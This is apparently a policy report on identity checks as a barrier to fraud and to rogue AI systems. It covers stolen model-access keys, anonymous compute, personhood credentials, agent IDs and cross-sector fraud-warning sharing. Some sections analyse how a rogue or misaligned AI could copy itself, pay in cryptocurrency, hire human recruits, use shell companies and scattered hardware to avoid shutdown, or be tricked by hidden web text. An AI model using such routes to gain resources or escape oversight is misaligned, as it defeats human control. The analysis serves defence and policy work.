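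A stolen key would be much less useful for a large or lasting project. The stolen credits were worth 1.2 percent of the estimated cost of training GPT-4, and they paid for using existing models, not for training a new one. The key worked only for publicly available models. METR keeps its keys for unreleased models and for models without safeguards separately, and believes the intruder reached none of them. Replacing the key ended the access. An attacker who needed continuous access would need about 17 stolen keys a year if each lasted three weeks, or about 180 if each lasted two days.

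Others may be willing to try. In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to advanced models, used AI agents heavily to probe METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR found no sign that they reached any private data.

### Small operations and large ones

Few hosts or owners of stolen keys publish how long access without identity checks lasts, so several of the durations below are inferred from who could end that access.

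| Channel | What it can supply | How long it lasts | Small operation | Large operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins in self-held wallets | Millions of dollars in minutes | Until the issuer freezes the wallet | Enough | Enough to move money, but many sellers will want a name |
| Escrow markets and informal brokers | At least tens of millions of dollars a day | Until closure, then a successor takes over | Enough | Enough for laundering |
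| Hosts that ask for no name or ignore complaints | Ordinary servers | Months or years | Enough | Too few AI chips |
| Peer-to-peer chip rental | Single machines, often with up to eight chips | While the owner keeps renting | Enough to run a large model | Not enough to train one |
| Privately owned hardware | A few servers in an ordinary building | Years | Enough, at a high initial cost | Needs industrial power and premises |
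| Hijacked machines | Many weak, scattered computers | Until the owners notice | Enough for work that splits up | Not enough |
| Stolen access keys | $82,000 to $600,000 of model use in the two cases | Days or weeks | Enough for a short project | Not enough unless the thefts continue |

For a small operation, these channels can fully replace those that check identity. Someone can receive stablecoins, rent a server with them and run a downloaded model without passing an identity check. Stricter checks at banks and large cloud providers could not stop this work, but they would make it less convenient, since the operator would lose the best models and most ordinary customers.

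An operation that needs thousands of connected AI chips has no comparable way to avoid identity checks. It can collect and move money anonymously, but suppliers of chips, power and buildings expect to know who their customers are. Its easiest option may be to spend some of that money on a company with a real director who can sign the contracts under his own name.

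## When the applicant is an AI system

A director who signs a contract on instructions from software still has a real name and face. An AI system has neither, and it has no legal standing, but it can fill in forms all day and run many copies of itself at once. These differences make some identity checks more effective against AI systems than against human fraudsters, and others less effective.

### How an AI system differs from a human fraudster

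A man who puts his own face on a forged driving licence has to fool only the document check, but an AI system has no face, so it has to fool the liveness check as well. At the laboratory error rates used earlier, it would succeed in about 0.19 percent of attempts, compared with 5.7 percent for the man. The second premise of the chokepoint argument, that checks stop many false applicants, therefore looks stronger here than for human fraud. But the laboratory did not test injected images, so the AI system's disadvantage could be much smaller. It has no disadvantage at a server company that asks only for an email address and a card.

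Repeated attempts make up for some of this. At 0.19 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is about 85 percent. Few people would apply 1,000 times, but software could. Each attempt uses up a document, however, and at the earlier hypothetical cost of $50 each, one usable identity would cost about $26,600 ($50 ÷ 0.00188). Applications from copies of the same model would probably also resemble one another, which would give a firm a pattern to look for.

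Paying a person would be much cheaper. One seller in the North Korean case charged $250 for a payment account in someone else's name. An AI system therefore has most reason to break the third premise, that verified access stays with the verified person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could soon plan crimes and hire people for the parts that need a human. Each person might know only their own task. The AI need not be misaligned, since its user could order the crime or an outsider could plant instructions that it follows.

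Christina Chapman's house held evidence about dozens of workers, whereas someone who had received a single parcel for an AI system could tell the police very little. But an operation that spreads its work over hundreds of people also has hundreds of potential witnesses, and its payments to them leave records.

Accountability also works less well, because an AI system that loses an account only has to replace it. The police can still arrest people who help the system, but helpers it has deceived may not realise they risk arrest. The US examiners' guidance on agents does not help when a human opens an account for an AI system, because the bank has no second person to identify.

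An AI system can avoid identity verification by paying directly in cryptocurrency, because a self-held wallet does not require a human owner. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is virtually the same as acquiring resources, because it is easy to exchange for goods and services. This is true of small purchases but less so of large chip clusters.

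### AI systems that copy themselves

In 2024 METR, the organisation whose stolen key is described in the previous section, described how AI systems might survive without human control. First, a capable model gets out through a theft, a leak or an open release. Copies of it then earn money, honestly or by fraud, and spend it on computing power to run more copies. Finally, they hide well enough that the authorities cannot shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier to this, and thought the copies could probably use shell companies to get around basic customer checks.

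*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a similar cycle. Today's agents typically stop running when their human operator stops paying for computing power. An agent that paid for its own computing power could keep running after its user lost interest or tried to shut it down.

The AI system's income would have to cover its costs. A model with ten trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, needs about 5,000 gigabytes of chip memory. Eight of the eight-chip machines described earlier would hold it with little memory to spare, so suppose it needs ten. At a hypothetical $2 per chip per hour, those 80 chips would cost about $117,000 a month. A one-trillion-parameter model could run on one machine for about $11,700 a month. Even the larger model would need about a tenth of the 758 H100s that trigger the US export rule.

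Researchers disagree about whether anyone could stop such a system from buying computing power. Those who think someone could say that fraud is hard to prevent but large purchases of chips are easier to control. Running more copies of itself would let the system do more work but would also make it easier to detect. A world that had agreed to slow down AI development could presumably also restrict sales to rogue systems, and the lawful companies competing with those systems would have far more chips.

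Others point to the many chips that nobody tracks, including graphics cards for gaming. Recruits could buy these in shops or set up a start-up as a front, and a system might need only one country with lax rules. If the copies worked in small, separate groups, discovering one group might not expose the rest. But the same people concede that governments could probably keep rogue systems away from most of the world's chips, and that a system could survive without being able to cause a catastrophe.

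The two sides are partly arguing about different goals, since keeping a rogue AI small is easier than eliminating it. Identity checks are more promising for limiting its size than for stopping replication altogether, because an anonymous customer can rent single machines but not large clusters.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes strong customer checks, or proof that the user is human, at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance platforms. It warns that finding a rogue AI's hardware might be effectively impossible. Shutting the system down is relatively simple while it remains in data centres, but may not be feasible once it has spread to personal computers. If cloud providers turn a rogue AI away, it may therefore have to use slower, scattered machines, but those machines will be harder to switch off.

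### Test results and a real intrusion attempt

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models had become much better at simplified self-replication tasks, such as passing identity checks and buying computing power, but were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so it may understate what newer ones can do.

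An AI agent can also try to enter a system without applying for an account. In May 2026, attackers used agents to look for security flaws in METR's public systems, so the agents didn't have to pass an identity check. If the attackers used a commercial model, an identity check by its developer might have helped identify them, but a downloaded model would have left no customer record.

### Proving that a user is a person

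An online service could ask its users to prove that they are human without asking who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential for this. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. This check includes a physical step, such as visiting in person or showing a passport. The applicant then keeps the credential on their phone.

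When a website asks for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. She has a different pseudonym on each website, and it stays the same on that site, so she cannot use the same credential to return after a ban. The issuer and the websites cannot link her pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

The design relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, as Adler and colleagues say they are. They favour several issuers, so that none has too much power over users. If there were three issuers and a website allowed one account per credential, a person could open up to three accounts. Someone who wanted 1,000 accounts would need credentials from at least 334 people. An AI system that needed one account at each of three firms could get them with one person's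 help, so personhood credentials would hinder mass registration far more than a small operation.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge several objections:

- People could sell or lend their credentials, or open an account honestly and then hand it over to an AI system. Expiry dates, repeated checks and limits on each credential would reduce this but not eliminate it.
- If it is easy to replace a lost credential, thieves have less reason to steal one, but dishonest users may be able to collect several.
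- About 850 million people have no official identification, so a system based on government documents could exclude them. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents.
- A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who do not exist.

Nobody can link the pseudonyms, which protects privacy but also prevents a website that catches a fraudster from using the credential to warn his server company. This weakens the fifth premise, that discovery at one firm leads others to close the fraudster's accounts. A bank also could not accept the credential in place of the name it must collect.

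Some of the authors worked at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company that led the initial development of Worldcoin, an existing proof-of-personhood system. The authors say they do not endorse any particular system. Worldcoin had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024, but that figure does not show how many people hold more than one credential or have sold theirs.

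### Identifying the agent and its owner

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The ID could also contain or link to information such as who runs the system, how it performed in safety tests and what incidents it has caused. An aircraft's tail number similarly links one particular plane to its maintenance record. If an instance started others, their IDs could refer back to it, so an investigator who found one instance might be able to trace the rest.

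An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in another organisation's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Encryption and digital signatures can help prevent these attacks, but an ID is only as trustworthy as whoever issued it. A rogue AI running on its own hardware would have no honest company to issue its ID.

The paper therefore recommends only limited experiments. For example, a payment service might slow down transactions from instances without IDs but should still serve them. That protects people whose software lacks an ID, though a patient attacker could accept the slower service. In a related argument, Adler and colleagues say that if most agents with trustworthy owners show personhood credentials, people will begin to distrust agents that do not. This would take time, because a missing credential means little while most honest agents lack one.

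An ID for the software does not by itself identify who is responsible for it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest linking agents to a person or company that can be held accountable for them, as a number plate links a car to its registered owner. The name need not be public, and a trusted intermediary could hold it in case of legal action.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, explain how this could work with existing login systems. Suppose the shopkeeper wants an agent to buy up to $500 of advertising a month until the end of June:

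1. She logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token containing information about her.
2. She registers the agent, which gets a token describing what it is.
3. She signs a third token that refers to the other two and sets out the agent's permissions, the spending limit and the expiry date.
4. The advertising platform checks all three before letting the agent spend her money.

This would show the platform that it is dealing with software, whom the software represents and what it may do. A firm limit can also contain the damage if someone tricks the agent or it turns out to be misaligned. However, the shopkeeper might have to repeat the authorisation at every service, and the identity provider could see which services her agent uses. If the agent asks for permission too often, she may start to approve requests without reading them. Some limits also work only if the other company enforces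 them.

South and colleagues would let the first token rest on anything from an email account to a stronger digital identity. If it rests only on an email account, the chain of delegation could lead back to a person who does not exist. Delegation would then prove that whoever controlled the account had given the agent permission, and the AI system itself could control the account.

### Verified customers who use agents

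Banks and platforms cannot block all software, because honest customers increasingly use it. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of newly published tools let agents read data and also take actions such as transferring assets.

Monitoring becomes harder when honest customers also use AI agents. Suppose a bank has 10,000 accounts, a rogue AI controls 20 of them, and the bank flags any account that appears to be run by software. If the test catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, about one flagged account in six is bad. Now suppose a fifth of the honest customers start using agents, and the test flags them all. Only about one flagged account in 100 is then bad, although the test detects software as accurately as before.

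Delegation tokens would help the bank recognise agents that have their owner's permission, but such an agent might still do something its owner never wanted. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a valid token does not stop an attacker from tricking a correctly authenticated agent into using its access against the wrong target. In each case below, the customer has passed an identity check and the agent has a valid token.

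| What happens | Who chose the action | Whom the firm can identify |
|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper's agent buys the advertising she asked for | The shopkeeper | The shopkeeper |
| Hidden text on a website tricks her agent into paying a fraudster | The fraudster | The shopkeeper |
| Her agent is misaligned and rents servers for its own use | The agent | The shopkeeper |
| A recruit opens an account and authorises a rogue AI to use it | The rogue AI | The recruit |

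Chan and colleagues note that a bank that has identified its customer will normally attribute her AI agent's actions to her. The law may do the same. South and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. They think it is still uncertain how agency law, which governs when one person is responsible for another's acts, will apply to more independent AI systems.

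Holding the customer responsible gives her a reason to choose a reliable agent and set a low spending limit. That helps in the second and third cases, where she is honest and does not want to lose her money. In the fourth case, the recruit will approve whatever limit the rogue AI asks for, so the bank has to rely on its own limits.

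## Sharing fraud warnings and closing accounts across sectors

A recruit who opens accounts for an AI system can pass every check at sign-up, and so can an impostor with a good enough false identity. After that, the firms depend on noticing misuse of one account and telling one another. The fifth premise of the chokepoint argument is that they do this, so that when one firm discovers misuse, the others close that customer's accounts.

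Closing a fraudster's account often does not keep them out of other institutions when there is no legal way to share warnings. HSBC (2022) explained that when a bank in Singapore identified a money mule and closed the account, usually nothing stopped the mule from opening another elsewhere, because confidentiality and data protection laws could prevent the first bank from warning the rest.

Reusing identifying details makes fraud cheap, but it also gives firms evidence they can share. An attacker who uses one identity at three firms shows each of them the same name, document number or face. Attackers who change names still tend to keep something, such as a phone, an address or the account that receives the money. Many of the North Korean workers, for example, used Christina Chapman's address.

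### Three accounts and one warning

Suppose an impostor has accounts with a bank, a server company and an advertising platform, and each firm has an independent 20 percent chance of detecting its false account each month. If the firms don't share warnings, each account has an 80 percent chance of surviving the first month. If they do, and one detection closes all three accounts, the accounts survive only if every firm misses. The chance of that is 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

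If an impostor needs just one account of any kind, sharing cuts her chance of still having one after a month from 99.2 percent (1 − 0.2³) to 51 percent. If she needs all three, her chance of keeping them is 51 percent with or without sharing, but sharing makes a loss harder to recover from, because she loses all three accounts and has to start again. Without sharing, in almost four out of five cases where she loses anything, she loses only one account and can try to replace it.

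A slow warning is worth much less. The table shows how long each account lasts on average, counting the month in which it closes.

| When the other firms act | Average life of each account |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 2.0 months |
| One month after the first detection | 2.6 months |
| Three months after | 3.5 months |
| Never | 5 months |

Even a one-day delay in sharing a fraud warning can be too long. The North Korean worker who called himself Dong C. started another job under the same name the day after a US agency dismissed him.

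Shared warnings are also less effective if the impostor gives each firm a different name. If the firms compare only names, each account still has an 80 percent chance of staying open through the month, the same as without sharing. If they also compare phones and payment details, and this links the accounts half the time, the chance falls to about 65 percent (0.8 × 0.9²).

The calculation also depends on the firms detecting different things. If all three used the same software and always caught the same impostors, they would learn nothing new from each other's warnings. This is a reason to share warnings between sectors as well as within them, since a bank sees payments, an advertising platform sees advertisements and an employer sees whether anyone does the work.

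False alarms are the main drawback of sharing warnings. Suppose 10,000 people have accounts at all three firms, 100 of them are impostors, and each firm wrongly flags 1 percent of its honest customers in a month. If a flag at any one firm closes a person's accounts at all three, about 49 impostors and 294 honest people lose all their accounts that month. Without sharing, an honest customer would have a one-in-a-million chance of losing all three in the same month.

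### Sharing between banks

In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. Taking part is voluntary, but institutions must register first. FinCEN (2020) listed insurers, mutual funds and card networks among the eligible types of institution, but server companies, advertising platforms and ordinary employers do not qualify.

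Many banks doubted that the protection covered fraud. On 12 June 2026 FinCEN replaced its guidance to confirm that it does, even if the bank has not identified any laundered proceeds. The U.S. Treasury gave examples of what banks may share, including video footage, IP addresses and cases where several accounts have the same or similar identifying details, as happens when someone reuses an identity.

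Banks may share fraud warnings in real time, and a bank that receives one may use it to decide whether to open or keep an account, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026). The sending bank does not need to know whether the person is a customer of the receiving bank, so it can warn other banks before an impostor reaches them.

The legal protection is less secure than the guidance suggests. Daniel Stipano, a former official at a US banking regulator, told American Banker that no court had tested it and that customers could still sue over wrongful disclosure (*Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). A later administration could also rewrite the guidance.

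Participation is also low. Sphinx's *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, a vendor's article, puts it at about 6,100 institutions, or 2 percent of the more than 324,000 that file reports under US anti-money-laundering law. A few large banks could still cover many customers. Nobody appears to have published how many accounts institutions close because of these warnings.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched a platform called COSMIC in April 2024 for sharing customer information with and among six large banks (DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered). It covers the misuse of companies and trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. According to Rahmat Lim's *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023 establishing platform to facilitate sharing* (2024), banks may share information only about customers who show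 several warning signs, and MAS keeps the list of signs private so that criminals cannot work around it.

A bank can ask another bank about a customer, send information unprompted, or put the customer on a watch list. Banks must check that list before opening an account and periodically afterwards, according to Vixio's *Singapore Publishes Further Requirements For COSMIC Data Sharing*. This is close to the mechanism in the fifth premise, although a bank does not have to refuse a listed customer.

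In COSMIC's first year, the banks closed 1,152 suspicious accounts, put 91 customers under closer monitoring and filed 461 additional reports of suspicious transactions, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026). The reports involved S$1.6 billion (US$1.2 billion), an average of about S$3.5 million each, which is much more than a false account used to rent a server would involve. The banks also detected two suspicious networks, Sun (2026) adds in *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*.

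This is the strongest evidence so far for the fifth premise, but it is incomplete. The figures combine closures at the bank that issued the warning with closures at the banks that received it, and only closures at the receiving banks show a warning spreading. The figures also omit how many of the customers were innocent and how many accounts the banks would have closed anyway.

MAS plans to add more banks and cover more kinds of crime within two years, according to Fintech News Singapore. MAS is also testing a system that pools transaction data from five banks to detect scams earlier. MLex's *Singapore central bank pilots cross-bank AI to detect scams earlier* (2026) reports that the trial uses hashing, which turns details such as account numbers into codes so computers can match records without displaying the original details.

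### Sharing beyond banks

Britain's Cifas database reaches further because its members include organisations other than banks. When a member records a fraud case, it places a marker against the person's name, which other members see when that person applies to them. The database also covers people who committed fraud under their real names. In 2025, members recorded more than 106,000 cases in which the genuine holder had misused an account, 43 percent more than the year before.

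Cifas says its members prevented £2.4 billion in fraud losses that year. That is about £5,400 for each recorded case, or seven times the average loss UK Finance reported on a fraudulent new card account. Cifas also covers larger products, so the figure is possible, but it depends on how much fraudsters would have taken if nobody had stopped them, which is hard to know.

The Global Signal Exchange lets technology companies share signs of scams, especially web addresses, so that an advertising platform can block a site that another company has reported. Google announced it in October 2024 with two non-profit organisations, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation. Google said it had contributed more than 100,000 addresses of bad merchants during the pilot. That number doesn't measure how much fraud was prevented, and some of the sites may have reappeared at new addresses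 the same day. Cifas joined the Exchange in July 2026, which could give British fraud investigators a way to share warnings with the platforms.

Shared Signals is a technical standard for services that have a user in common. The OpenID Foundation, an industry body, finalised it in September 2025, and any service can adopt it. One service sends another a signed message to report, for example, that it has ended a user's session or disabled her account, and it can give a reason, such as hijacking or bulk registration. If a thief takes over the Google account that the shopkeeper uses to log in to her server company, Google could alert the company within seconds, and the company could log the thief out.

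This works because both services already recognise the same login. A customer's bank and advertising platform usually have no such link, and a warning that an account has been hijacked does not show whether its owner is honest. There appears to be no published count of accounts closed because of warnings sent through the Exchange or Shared Signals.

### The missing links

The table shows which warnings these five systems can carry between the kinds of firm an attacker might need.

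| Firm that discovers the fraud | Firm that needs the warning | Available channel |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Another bank | Section 314(b), COSMIC or Cifas, depending on the country |
| Bank | Advertising platform | Global Signal Exchange, mainly for web addresses |
| Advertising platform | Domain registrar | Global Signal Exchange, mainly for web addresses |
| Advertising platform | Bank | No general channel for the customer's identity |
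| Server company | Bank, or another server company | Shared Signals, if they share a login |
| Employer | Another employer | Cifas's database of dishonest employees, for members |
| Employer | Bank or payment firm | No general channel outside Cifas |

Sectors mostly share information about websites and logins. This can get a fraudster's website taken down while the bank account behind it stays open. An identity wallet credential can be used across sectors, but revoking it does not close existing accounts.

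Direct agreements can fill some of the gaps. Meta said in October 2024 that information from two British banks, NatWest and Metro Bank, had helped it remove about 20,000 accounts belonging to a network that sold fake concert tickets. The banks had heard from the victims and Meta could see which accounts were connected, so neither could have found the whole network as easily alone.

The North Korean scheme mostly involved the gaps in the last two rows. An employer that discovered a false worker knew his name, the address where it had sent the laptop and the account that received his wages. The next employer needed the name and address, and the payment firm needed the account details. The first employer could tell the police, but an investigation may take months, and by then most of the wages would have gone abroad.

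### Wrongful exclusion and appeals

A customer whom one bank wrongly suspects of fraud can usually go to another. A shared warning may prevent this, and under an effective cross-sector system she could lose a bank account, a website and a job because of one mistake. Complaints about Cifas markers to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, illustrate how this can happen.

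In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5919264*, a man had trouble arranging insurance and learned that HSBC had placed a marker against him. He said a thief had stolen his phone and opened accounts, loans and policies in his name. If he was right, HSBC had marked a victim of identity fraud as a fraudster. In *DRN-5984856*, a woman found two markers against her after she was unable to open accounts elsewhere. An investigator thought HSBC had been entitled to record her because she had left a previous address off her application, which she disputed.

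A marker meant to protect someone can also cause them problems. TSB recorded a man as a victim of impersonation after he denied applying for an account, and he believed the marker made it harder for him to open one. He later said he had made the application himself, according to *DRN-5989298*.

Harm is also hard to prove. In *DRN-6168203* (2026), a man blamed a marker for losing a mortgage, being refused one account and having another closed. The ombudsman was not persuaded that the marker alone had caused these problems, and considered Barclays' offer of £200 reasonable. A firm may have several reasons for refusing someone and explain none of them, so the customer often lacks evidence of which one mattered.

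These customers at least found out, whereas US banks that share information under section 314(b) are not liable for failing to tell the person concerned. An MAS spokesperson said it was not advisable to inform people on COSMIC's list because criminals could cover their tracks (Devaraj and Wong, 2024, *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*). That concern is reasonable, but innocent customers cannot appeal against a listing they don't know about.

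Privacy law limits sharing for similar reasons. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, preventing fraud is a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as necessary. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that this restriction can apply to a credit agency's score if lenders rely on it heavily. It could also apply to a fraud score that automatically closed accounts at several firms.

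Competition law is a further obstacle. Rivals who compare customer lists may learn more about one another's business than they need to stop fraud, and an agreement to refuse the same customers can amount to a boycott. A closed warning system also favours its members. If six large banks share warnings but a small bank receives none, the customers they reject may move to the small bank.

### Proposed safeguards

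Most of the safeguards are meant to ensure that a warning starts an investigation. In Singapore, banks must assess the customer themselves, consider other sources and give her a chance to explain her behaviour. Global Compliance News' *Singapore MAS proposes information sharing platform to prevent money laundering terrorism financing* (2021) also describes a requirement to document the decision. In Britain, Gherson, a law firm that handles such disputes, says in *Challenging a CIFAS marker* that a bank needs reasonable grounds, not just a suspicion, to believe that someone committed fraud or a financial crime before it records a marker.

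In the earlier example, if the three firms closed all of a customer's accounts only when at least two of them had separately flagged that customer, the number of honest people who lose all three accounts in a month would fall from 294 to about three. The number of impostors who lose all three would also fall, from 49 to about ten, although each firm could still close its own account for any customer it had flagged.

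That rule gives up most of the benefit of sharing. As a compromise, a firm that receives a warning could lower the customer's spending limit or review the account, and close it only if it finds something wrong itself. COSMIC's banks did something like this with the 91 customers they chose to monitor. A lower limit is easier to reverse than a closure, and it helps contain the damage while the review is under way.

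Other safeguards limit who can see the information and what they can do with it. US banks may use the information they receive only to fight money laundering and the fraud behind it. MAS can see everything the banks share on COSMIC and check that they use the platform properly, and it arranges regular security audits. Cloud providers could use the cryptographic matching that Egan and Heim suggested to compare their customer lists. This would protect the privacy of customers on only one list, but a person who appears on both lists by mistake would still need someone with the power to correct the error.
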